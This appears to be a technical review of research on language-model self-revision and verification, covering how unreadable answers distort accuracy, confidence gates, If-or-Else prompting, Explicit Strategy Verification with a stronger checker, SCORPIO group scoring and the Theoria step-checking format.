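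Suppose a model works out the right answer to 80 of 100 problems. Its first replies are long, and 10 of those 80 hit the token limit just before the line with the answer, so the model scores 70%. When asked to check its work, it replies briefly, gives the same answers in readable form and scores 80%. Revision seems to have added 10 points, although no answer changed. If instead the first replies are short and the revisions repeat the whole solution, 10 revisions with correct answers might hit the limit, and accuracy would seem to fall from 80% to 70%.

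Unreadable answers are common on some benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 2.6% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers on MMLU and 25.2% of its answers on GPQA. Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can be worse than marking them wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, so leaving out the other 998 would give it a score of 100%.

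An answer-checking layer can fail the same way. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a layer that looks up chemical formulas in a database and corrects the wrong ones. About half of Claude Haiku 4.5's formulas were wrong, but the layer corrected almost none of them, because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters that the layer couldn't read.

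### Splitting the change into parts

Chen and colleagues sort the questions by whether the program could read the first answer, the revised answer, both or neither. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, so the change in accuracy splits exactly:

change in accuracy = content part + newly readable part − no longer readable part.

The content part covers only questions with two readable answers. It is the number that went from wrong to right, minus the number that went from right to wrong, divided by the total number of questions. The newly readable part is the share of all questions that went from an unreadable answer to a right one. The no longer readable part is the share that went from a right answer to an unreadable one. Questions with two unreadable answers count as wrong both times and add nothing.

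In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 85 have readable answers both before and after revision. Revision corrects 3 of these answers and makes 5 correct ones wrong, so the content part is −2 points. Another 12 answers become readable, and 9 of them are right. Two become unreadable, one of which was right. Accuracy rises by −2 + 9 − 1, or 6 points, even though revision lowered accuracy on the questions where both answers were readable.

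The sum is exact, but the content part does not cleanly measure reasoning. It covers only questions with two readable answers, and the revision partly determines which questions those are, so the subgroup is selected by its outcome, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if hard problems lead to long replies that run out of tokens, the content part mostly describes easier problems. An unreadable first answer may also have been wrong, in which case the revision did correct it. In the example, the true effect on the answers could range from −3 points, if all the newly readable answers had been right from the start, to +7, if none had.

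### Twenty-nine tests and two sets of prompts

The main experiment covers 29 combinations of model and task, with 164 to 400 questions each. The models are Qwen3.5 at 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4 at 12 billion. The tasks include mathematics, programming, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, then reviewed its answer up to twice without outside help. The Qwen models were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and the study did not test whether this affects the results.

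The first prompts caused many unreadable answers. Models sometimes copied the placeholder "answer" instead of filling it in, and the request for a review led to long solutions that exceeded the token limit. Chen and colleagues rewrote the prompts, raised the token limits and excluded combinations in which 25% or more of the first or revised answers were unreadable. They chose this rule after seeing the problem. They also kept eight of the original runs for comparison. The table gives changes in percentage points. ARC is the set of science questions that Phalod used.

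| Model and task | First prompts: total | First prompts: content | Rewritten prompts: total | Rewritten prompts: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 | −5.3 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −9.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.4 | +8.0 | −2.3 |
| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
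| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

In three rows, an apparent loss became an apparent gain while the content part changed by less than 3 points. Someone who ran only one set of prompts on the 2-billion-parameter model would have concluded that revision lowers its MMLU score by 5 points or raises it by 8, depending on the set.

The pattern is less consistent than Chen and colleagues suggest when they write that formatting tracks the total in every row. For the smallest model on ARC, the sign reversed because the content part fell by 9 points. The first version of the program could also read a stray letter in the working as the chosen option, so the early ARC figures are unreliable. New prompts can also change a model's reasoning as well as its formatting.

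With the rewritten prompts, formatting had a larger effect than content in most of the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable. The median difference was 5.5 points (p = 0.0017). The 9-billion-parameter model gained 10.3 points on competition mathematics, almost all of it from newly readable answers. Gemma-4 gained 4.0 points on MMLU without changing any readable answers.

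### Forcing a readable answer

The 9-billion-parameter model gained 14.5 points on MMLU, of which only 0.8 came from content and 13.7 came from newly readable answers. This split alone doesn't show whether the 13.7 points include real corrections.

Chen and colleagues therefore took the replies the models had already written, both first and revised, and made the model add a final answer to each. They blocked every token except the option letters, or except digits and number punctuation for arithmetic, so the program could read every answer. If the apparent gain came only from formatting, the change in accuracy should now shrink to the content part. They measured how far it moved:

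gap closed = 1 − |forced change − content part| / |original change − content part|.

For the 9-billion model on MMLU, the change fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, so the gap closed is 1 − 4.5/13.7, or 67%.

| Model and task | Original change | Content part | Forced change | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |
| 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
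| 4B, CommonsenseQA | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8B, MMLU | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |

The median is 71%. Chen and colleagues ran the test on 14 combinations and say the median covers eight of them, but only these six meet their condition that at least 8% of first answers be unreadable. The two combinations that they say closed the entire gap fall below that cut-off.

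About 5 points of the gain on MMLU remain for both larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest that either revision corrected some of the unreadable answers, or forcing an answer prompted the model to do slightly more than restate its earlier one. The first explanation seems quite possible, because a reply that runs out of tokens halfway through a solution may not contain an answer yet, and revision lets the model finish. That is a real gain for the user, though a higher token limit on the first attempt might provide it without a second call.

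An earlier test, which used the first set of prompts, gives an example of a pure formatting effect. The researchers took the 4-billion model's unreadable replies to arithmetic problems and had it continue from "Therefore, my final answer is" for up to 32 tokens. It gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% after a full revision. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, however, the full revision recovered more answers than the short continuation.

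### Two much larger models

To check whether the pattern holds at larger scale, Chen and colleagues tested Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters but uses about 55 billion for each token. They call these tests the frontier arm, though stronger commercial models exist. Accuracy rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points in the five combinations they ran, and the content part was zero in all five. In two of them, a few answers changed, but as many became correct as became wrong.

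These tests have little statistical power. The largest gain, Hy3's 27.5 points on MMLU, comes from only 153 questions, because the free service stopped offering the model partway through. The program couldn't read 49% of the first answers, so only about 78 questions had two readable answers. Even if none of these answers changed, the true rate of change could be almost 4%. Four of the five combinations would also have failed the main experiment's 25% rule. The large total gains therefore mainly show that the token limits and answer patterns suited these models badly.

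### The score that a gate needs

Chen and colleagues also worked out how good a score has to be for a gate to make revision pay. They start from the condition that follows from the accuracy identity in the first section:

share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged > (initial accuracy × damage rate) / ((1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate).

Revising everything makes the left side 1. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must then be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%. So at 95%, no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

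A gate can usually meet the condition by flagging almost nothing. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, nearly all of the very lowest scores belong to wrong answers, even when AUROC is barely above 0.5. But a gate that flags three answers in a thousand isn't worth building, so Chen and colleagues require a gain of at least one percentage point. The "calibration floor" of the title is the lowest AUROC that can produce this gain at the best threshold.

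With the repair rate of 40% and damage rate of 20% from the first section's example, the minimum AUROC is about 0.72 at 80% accuracy and about 0.96 at 95%. Above 97.5%, even a perfect score adds less than a point, because only 40% of the remaining errors would be repaired. Less favorable rates raise the minimum sharply. In a simulation with 74% accuracy, a repair rate of 28% and a damage rate of 96%, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 could add at most 0.26 points.

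Formatting can make this test meaningless, because counting newly readable answers as repairs inflates the repair rate and makes the minimum AUROC too low. For two of the small-model combinations, the raw figures gave a minimum of about 0.002, which almost any score would pass. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the rates only from questions with two readable answers.

### Small models lack the score, larger ones lack the repairs

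The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed many of their readable answers, usually for the worse. On three shared tasks, they changed a median of 11.5% of their readable answers, compared with 0.5% for the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. A good gate could have blocked some of the harmful changes, but the scores were too weak. On ARC, the smallest model's best score had an AUROC of 0.646, below the required 0.836. The 2-billion-parameter model came closest, with 0.739 on arithmetic against a minimum of 0.764.

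A direct test of every threshold, which did not assume bell curves, found no reliable one-point gain in any of the six small-model combinations. It used only 114 to 147 questions per combination, so it could have missed a modest gain. The comparison included only four Qwen models, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

The larger models sometimes had usable scores but changed too few readable answers for a gate to matter. Across 19 combinations, the highest upper confidence limit for a perfect gate's gain was about 3.6 points over the better of two simple policies, never revising and always revising. Most of the estimated gains were close to zero.

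Only the 9-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA had both a high enough score (0.767, with a minimum of 0.710) and enough useful changes to select from. But when the researchers fixed the type of score in advance and tested the gate on new questions, the gate added only 0.5 points and did not reliably beat one that flagged answers at random.

A better score doesn't make answers more accurate if the model can't produce the right one. Polat and colleagues added a check to their chemistry layer that measured whether sampled answers agreed. The layer then caught about 95% of wrong formation energies (a property of materials), up from 19%, but accuracy did not improve. Unlike the database, the new check gave the model no correct value to use.

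### If-or-Else prompting

Some papers on gates do report gains. *Confidence Matters* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed If-or-Else prompting, in which the model acts as its own gate. After its first answer, the model gets a prompt to keep the answer if it is "very confident" and to update it otherwise. If the second answer differs from the first, the model gets another prompt to review both and choose the better one. The method uses no separate score, and the researchers treat a model as confident if it keeps its answer.

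The idea came from a test with GPT-3.5 on 100 arithmetic problems. The model answered 87 of them consistently when asked repeatedly. Telling it that its answer had problems lowered accuracy on those 87 from 82.8% to 77.4%, but raised accuracy on the other 13 from 27.7% to 39.2%.

Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the If-or-Else results when they ran the prompts from the released code on 400 GSM8K problems. The last two rows of the table show their results, and the other rows come from the original study.

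| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | If-or-Else | With final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (version 0613) | 74.9% | 74.1% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | 80.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 88.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-Medium | 84.8% | 62.5% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | not tested | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | not tested | 85.5% | 88.2% |

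The content part was zero for the 4-billion-parameter model and +0.5 points for the 9-billion-parameter one, so the small losses came from formatting. The prompts require the answer to be between pairs of hash marks, which Qwen models also use for headings, so the program misread some answers.

The gain did not reproduce on other models, but that does not refute the original result. OpenAI retired the GPT-3.5 version with the largest gain in 2024, so nobody can repeat that test. The released prompt also says "confident" instead of "very confident", and in the original study that wording scored 76.4% instead of 77.1%. The gain to be reproduced was smaller than Chen and colleagues state. They credit the If-or-Else prompt alone with 3.6 points, but it added 2.2, and the final choice added the rest.

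In the original study, telling a model to find problems lowered its accuracy on these questions, and the If-or-Else prompt avoided that loss. This explains most of the prompt's advantage for GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, since it beat their first answers by less than a point. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison, and in their test the If-or-Else prompt alone lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4 points.

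### A gate that checks the evidence

Gating has worked better where the model can compare its answer with a document. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, tested this on questions about company filings with Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B. The model first reads the evidence and its draft and answers five yes-or-no questions about possible errors, such as whether a figure belongs to the wrong year. A small statistical model turns these replies and some features of the text into a prediction of how much of the answer is missing or wrong. The layer allows a repair only if that share is at least

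damage rate / (repair rate + damage rate).

On FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports, the average repair rate was 6.8% and the damage rate 8.1%. The threshold was therefore about 0.54, and the gate sent 44% of drafts for repair. For those drafts, the layer specified what to check and where, and limited what the model could change.

On 1,147 FinQA questions, Mistral-Small-24B got 70.2% right with its first answers, 69.7% after an ordinary request to check and revise, and 73.0% with the full system. Repairing every draft instead of using the gate lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, almost the whole gain. Removing the limit on edits lowered it by 4.0 points, so the gate helped only when edits were limited. Besides using a program that looks for a number, Guo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each required fact was right before and after repair. Its judgments agreed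 with human judgments 91.8% of the time.

The gate saves less computation than one that uses only a score, because asking the five questions requires a model call for every draft. The system used an average of 5,343 tokens per question after the first answer, compared with 3,417 for the ordinary check. It also needed labeled data for each model and task, including 6,251 questions for FinQA.

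## Explicit Strategy Verification: the same checks by the solver and by a stronger model

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (November 2026) introduces Explicit Strategy Verification (ESV), in which the solver answers each question four times and a checker chooses among the answers. ESV doesn't edit the answers, unlike the repairs in the test on company filings, which helped only when the layer limited what the model could change. The paper compares the solver and a stronger model as checkers, using the same checks on the same answers.

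### From four answers to one

The solver samples four solutions to a problem, with enough randomness that they can differ. A program groups the solutions whose answers match. If all four agree, the layer returns that answer without checking it. Otherwise, it sends the checker one solution for each distinct answer in a single call, without showing how many solutions reached each answer.

For every solution, the checker names the strategy, quotes each fact in the problem that the strategy depends on, and marks whether the solution used that fact as stated. It also lists the conditions the method needs, such as a number being positive, and marks whether they hold for this problem. It then finds the first step where the solutions differ and labels each solution sound or flawed.

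Ordinary code makes the final choice. A solution passes if the checker marked it sound and flagged no misused fact or broken condition. If one solution passes, the layer returns its answer. If several pass, the layer returns whichever of their answers has the most votes, and if none pass, it keeps the majority answer.

In one test problem, Sara earns "$4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first 4 times". Suppose the question is how many times she must mow to earn $60. (The $60, the four answers and the good checker's reply are invented.) Two samples solve 4x = 60 and answer 15, wrongly assuming she is paid for every mowing. One sample solves 4(x − 4) = 60 and correctly answers 19. The last sample sets up the same equation but subtracts 4 at the end instead of adding it, and answers 11. A vote returns 15 because it is the only answer given twice.

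A good checker quotes the clause about the first four times, marks 4x as a misuse of it, and finds the error that led to 11. Only 19 passes, so the layer returns 19. In the published transcript, the solver checked its own work on this problem, quoted the clause word for word, marked 4x as matching it, and called the solution sound. The rule would then return 15 even if 19 also passed, because 15 has more votes.

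### The stronger checker gains and the solver loses

The researchers took problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and JEEBench (questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering schools). They also had a model write a variant of each problem with one condition changed. In about half the variants, as in Sara's problem, the original method gives a wrong answer. In the rest, it still works but gives a different number.

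The solvers were Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, plus Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K only. The stronger checker was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt, candidate answers and rule were the same for both checkers. In the table, a problem counts once for each solver that answered it.

| Benchmark | Cases | Majority of four | Solver checks | gpt-oss-120b checks | Right answer among the four |
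|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,170 | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | 976 | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| JEEBench | 772 | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 41.8% |

Checks by gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy over the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. They turned 148 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong. When the solver did the checking, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, as 79 wrong answers became right and 157 right answers became wrong. The drop on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. An older method, Universal Self-Consistency, shows the solver its own four samples and asks which is most consistent with the others. It changed accuracy by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points, none of which is statistically significant.

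gpt-oss-120b also gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original problems, which suggests that its gains don't come only from how the researchers selected the variants. They kept a variant only if gpt-oss-120b and one other model could solve it, but they didn't filter the original problems this way.

The researchers examined 41 self-checks on problems where the original method no longer worked. In 83% of them, the solver discussed the changed condition but still approved the solution that misused it, so the solvers' mistakes as checkers did not come mainly from overlooking that condition.

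### How good a verdict has to be to overturn a vote

The vote is also evidence of whether an answer is right, so a verdict has to be strong enough to outweigh it. On GSM8K problems set aside for development, answers with one of the four votes were right 9.7% of the time, answers with two votes 51.1%, and answers with three 77.8%. The corresponding odds are 0.107 (9.7 / 90.3), 1.04 and 3.50.

The strength of a "sound" verdict is its likelihood ratio:

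likelihood ratio = share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass.

Replacing the majority answer with a challenger makes sense only if

likelihood ratio > odds that the majority is right / odds that the challenger is right.

Suppose three samples give 15, which has odds of 3.50, and one gives 19, which has odds of 0.107. For approval of 19 to bring its odds level with those of 15, it must carry a likelihood ratio of 3.50 / 0.107, or a little over 32. When the solvers checked themselves on GSM8K, 57.0% of right answers and 36.5% of wrong ones passed, a ratio of only 1.6. Their approval raises the odds for 19 from 0.107 to 0.17, still far below 3.50. When gpt-oss-120b did the checking, 86.7% of right answers and 1.8% of wrong ones passed, a ratio of 47.5. Its approval raises the odds for 19 to about 5.1, which makes 19 the better choice.

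A challenger with one vote needs a ratio of about 9.7 to overturn a majority with two. The solver's verdict also falls far short of this, reaching at most 2.3 even with the added evidence of a "flawed" verdict on the majority answer. Its verdicts are good enough to break a tie, where any ratio above 1 helps, but ESV's rule also lets them overturn real majorities. The researchers fixed these thresholds before measuring either checker, so the condition predicted both results.

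Overturning strong majorities is risky even for gpt-oss-120b. Over the whole GSM8K test, the ratio needed to overturn a three-to-one vote was 51.9, slightly more than the checker's 47.5. Across the three benchmarks, 27 of its 169 changes overturned such votes. Those 27 included 22 of the repairs but also three of the four losses. The required ratio is much lower where majorities are less reliable, such as 3.6 on JEEBench.

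### The structured form does worse than a free verdict

ESV's quotations and checklists are supposed to make the checker commit to specific claims about the problem. To test whether they help, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the same solutions in the same order with a much simpler prompt. The model had to work out which solution, if any, was right and pick it.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
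|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ESV | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Added tokens, ESV | 43.6% | 82.9% | 100.3% |
| Added tokens, free-form | 20.7% | 48.7% | 68.5% |
| Waiting time, vote alone | 6.5 s | 31.8 s | 31.4 s |
| Waiting time, ESV | 13.7 s | 72.9 s | 92.0 s |
| Waiting time, free-form | 10.0 s | 44.7 s | 73.0 s |

The free-form judge was more accurate on all three benchmarks, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, and it used fewer tokens. The difference on GSM8K amounts to seven cases, but the differences on the other two benchmarks are well beyond what chance would explain.

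ESV did worse because its checker passed too few right answers: 86.7% of them on GSM8K, 60.8% on MATH-500 and only 25.0% on JEEBench. ESV keeps the majority answer when no solution passes, so on JEEBench it kept a wrong majority answer in 109 of the 138 cases where another sample was right. Loosening the rule to accept every solution that the checker called sound, regardless of its other marks, gave exactly the same accuracy. The researchers could not explain why the checker became so strict. On JEEBench, the solutions it rejected tended to be shorter than the ones it passed, which is evidence against the explanation that longer solutions give it more to object to.

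The free-form prompt may have an advantage because it invites the checker to solve the problem and look for a matching answer. On JEEBench, the checker made no choice in 68.4% of the cases where the samples disagreed, but when it did choose, it was right 98.1% of the time.

The structured form adds a label for the kind of error. On GSM8K, the checker correctly labeled 75.6% of the answers that came from misapplying the original method as misusing a fact. It also gave that label to 55.7% of wrong answers on the other problems, so the label is informative but far from specific. On the other two benchmarks, the two rates did not differ significantly.

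### What the check adds to the bill

The table gives added tokens as a percentage of the tokens used for the four samples. ESV's 44%, 83% and 100% would therefore be enough for roughly two to four more samples from the solver. The researchers did not test that larger vote, but going from three samples to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points, so more voting would probably not match ESV. The percentages count tokens from gpt-oss-120b and from a small solver equally, although their prices may differ.

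Skipping the check when the samples agree saves the most tokens on easy problems. The solvers agreed on 74% of GSM8K cases, and 98% of those unanimous answers were right. If ESV had checked every GSM8K case, it would have added 168% to the token count instead of 44%. On JEEBench, the solvers agreed on only 10% of cases, and 46% of those unanimous answers were wrong, so skipping the check saved few tokens and let many errors through.

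### Using the stronger model as the solver

If gpt-oss-120b is available to check the answers, it could also answer the questions itself. The researchers did not test this. The result would mean little on the changed problems, since gpt-oss-120b had to be able to solve those, but it is the most important missing comparison on the original problems.

Other evidence suggests that the stronger model would do far better on competition mathematics by solving the problems alone. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b got 96% right on MATH, the 5,000-problem benchmark that MATH-500 comes from, with an average of 581 tokens of reasoning. On the original MATH-500 problems in the ESV study, the small solvers got 57.6% right by voting, 64.3% with ESV and 67.4% with free-form judging. At least one of the four samples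 was right on only 70.1% of the problems, which is the most that a perfect checker could have achieved. Checking also took a lot of computation, since the free-form judge added about 2,200 tokens per problem. The two studies used different selections of problems, but that could hardly explain a gap of almost 30 points.

For grade-school arithmetic, the evidence suggests the opposite. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 88% on GSM8K, less than the 90.6% that the small solvers reached by voting on the original problems. It would be strange for a model to do worse on grade-school problems than on competition problems, so the prompt or the scoring method may have lowered the result.

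*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) makes the comparison directly, with 48 pairs of a weaker and a stronger model. When the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's answer, the result was 3.0 points less accurate than the stronger model alone and cost 2.8 times as much. Choosing between the two models' answers gained 1.2 points over the stronger model alone, at 1.9 times the cost. A perfect choice would have gained 7.6 points.

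Pairing a weak solver with a strong checker makes the most sense when the solver's samples take very little compute and often include the right answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that checking by GPT-4o helps weak-to-medium solvers most and closes much of the gap between them and stronger solvers. As the solver improves, GPT-4o rejects a much smaller share of its wrong answers.

Builders who already use the best model available have no stronger checker, and they may also have less to gain from one. On GSM8K, solvers with 24 to 72 billion parameters got 96.9% of problems right by voting, and at least one of their four samples was right on 99.0%. Better selection could help more on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, always picking the best of five attempts would gain GPT-6 Astra 13.0 points over a single attempt and Fable 5.1 20.9 points.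 The practical question is how much of that gain such models can achieve by judging their own attempts more carefully.

### Why repeated self-checking stops helping

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* by having models score their own solutions repeatedly. They measured ranking error, which is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem where the wrong one scores at least as high. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is 1 minus the AUROC.

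If a procedure misranks a pair with probability p, that probability splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias, or systematic error. The second is the variance, or random error, which is zero if the procedure always ranks the pair the same way, rightly or wrongly.

In an invented example, a model scores ten pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong solution. In a single round, it misranks each of the first nine pairs 20% of the time and the tenth 80% of the time. Its average ranking error is 0.26, of which 0.10 is systematic and 0.16 is random. Averaging each solution's scores over enough rounds removes the random error, so the model ranks the first nine pairs correctly every time. But the wrong solution in the tenth pair has the higher average score, so the model always misranks that pair, and the systematic error stays at 0.10 however many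 rounds are added.

Buvanesh and colleagues wanted to remove the random error with as little computation as possible. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the solutions into random groups of four and has the model score the solutions in each group together, from 1 to 10. It repeats this with new groups, averages each solution's scores and returns the solution with the highest average. For 128 solutions, a round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring them one at a time.

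Seeing solutions side by side can also reduce the systematic error. One competition problem asks for the smallest possible value of a product of three positive numbers. Of 128 solutions by gpt-oss-20b, 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, so a vote would choose 576. When the model scored one of those wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 tries. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 tries. If another solution in the group gave 1/576, that answer gave reason to doubt the assumption.

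With Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, SCORPIO beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on competition mathematics and puzzles, and matched it on programming. Accuracy then levelled off at an average of 14.3 points, across two models and three benchmarks, below the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128.

More rounds did not close the gap because most of the ranking error was systematic, and extra rounds changed that part little. Between 10 and 20 rounds, random error fell by 19% to 28%, while systematic error changed by 8% at most. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that its share would reach 91% to 99% as the number of rounds grows. This estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the data, so the measured shares are firmer evidence.

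Gemini-3.1-Pro showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with eight attempts per task. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. Systematic error stopped falling while random error kept shrinking. Here the model compared summaries of its attempts, so some of the systematic error may come from details the summaries left out.

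### A stronger judge or merely a different one

The ESV experiment can't separate the effect of the checker's strength from the effect of its independence from the solvers, because the checker differed from them in several ways at once. It was larger, came from a different model family (a group of models that share a developer and design) and was trained in long reasoning.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) supports using a checker that is independent of the solver. Across 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks, it compared the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted with the solver's overall accuracy. The difference was smallest when models checked themselves, larger within a family and largest across families. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. A second check also found little to catch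 in models trained to reason, since Qwen3 already checked itself in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, the averages across families include many pairs in which a strong model checks a weaker one, whose answers leave more room for improvement.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) find that independence matters less than it seems. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false statements at rates a and b, that happens at the rate

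a × b + correlation × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false statements are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. Probes on models' activations gave these correlations, which average 0.36 for pairs in the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The measured rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models judged ready-made statements, though, and their errors may overlap more when one judges another's reasoning.

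Replacing the judge in SCORPIO gives the most direct evidence. Buvanesh and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's solutions and had gpt-oss-20b score them. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on competition mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the solver's own family, also reduced systematic error and raised accuracy on both, so the judge doesn't have to come from a different family. Gemma-4-E4B, which does, had about the same systematic error as the solver on programming. The two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases, so combining their scores might help even though replacing one with the other would not.

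Combining many judges has limits too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models, so a builder checking one of the best models will have trouble finding an equally capable judge that makes different errors.

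## Theoria: rewriting an answer as steps that can be checked or declined

gpt-oss-120b was a less accurate checker when it used ESV's checklist than when it gave a free verdict. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, July 2026) relies on structure even more heavily than ESV does. One model answers a question, another rewrites the answer as a series of small changes, and further models check each change separately. Theoria returns the answer only if every change passes, and otherwise declines to answer. It is meant to pick out answers that a user can rely on, so the measures that matter are coverage and precision.

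### From an answer to a list of changes

The solver writes an ordinary answer with its reasoning. A second role, the formalizer, turns this into a sequence of states. Each state is a list of short statements about what the argument has established so far, and its first entry reads "ANSWER = ?" until the last step fills it in. Every step from one state to the next carries one of three justifications:

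- **Citation:** a theorem, definition, law or rule of inference, which has to exist and apply here.
- **Computation:** arithmetic, algebra or going through a list of cases.
- **Problem-given:** a fact that the problem states directly. Anything the problem only implies needs a citation or a computation.

The central rule, which Saldivar and Slivinski call completeness of change, is

changes from the old state to the new one ⊆ changes that the justification permits.

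The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. A step can therefore fail even if the new state is true, because the justification has to account for the whole difference. The initial state has no justification, so a separate judge checks that it contains only facts from the problem and leaves the answer open.

In an invented example, a solver is asked to find every real number x for which x² = 3x. The solver divides both sides by x and answers 3. The initial state contains "ANSWER = ?", "x is a real number" and "x² = 3x".

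| Attempt | Statement added | Justification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x = 3 | Computation: divide both sides by x | Fails, because division requires x ≠ 0 |
| Second | x ≠ 0 | None of the three types fits | Fails |
| Third | x(x − 3) = 0 | Computation: subtract 3x and factor | Passes |
| | x = 0 or x = 3 | Citation: a product is zero only if one of its factors is | Passes |
| | ANSWER = 0 and 3 | Computation: both values satisfy the equation | Passes |

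The solver's text omits the premise that x is not 0. The formalizer has to add it as a separate entry to justify the division. Nothing in the problem supports this premise, and it is false for one of the two solutions.

Saldivar and Slivinski split the chance of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

Suppose ordinary prose leaves 30% of hidden premises unexposed and a judge misses 10% of the exposed ones (both numbers are invented). The judge then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, of all the hidden premises. If the format exposed every premise, the same judge would miss only 10%.

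The format can't guarantee that every premise is stated, because the formalizer is a language model and may leave one out, as it did in the first attempt above. A judge still has to notice the missing premise, but only has to look for it within one step.

### Judging, repair and refusal

The judges run in parallel, and each has a prompt for one type of justification. The computation judge redoes the calculation, the citation judge checks that the cited result exists and applies, and the third judge compares the claim with the problem's text. Their prompts include a warning that language models make things up and an instruction to look for errors.

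Judges with such prompts also reject harmless steps. Gupta and colleagues include a 16-step proof that there are infinitely many primes. The citation judge rejected step 2 because the formalizer had shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". Another model call, the pedantry filter, overruled the rejection, which it can do only if every objection is trivial.

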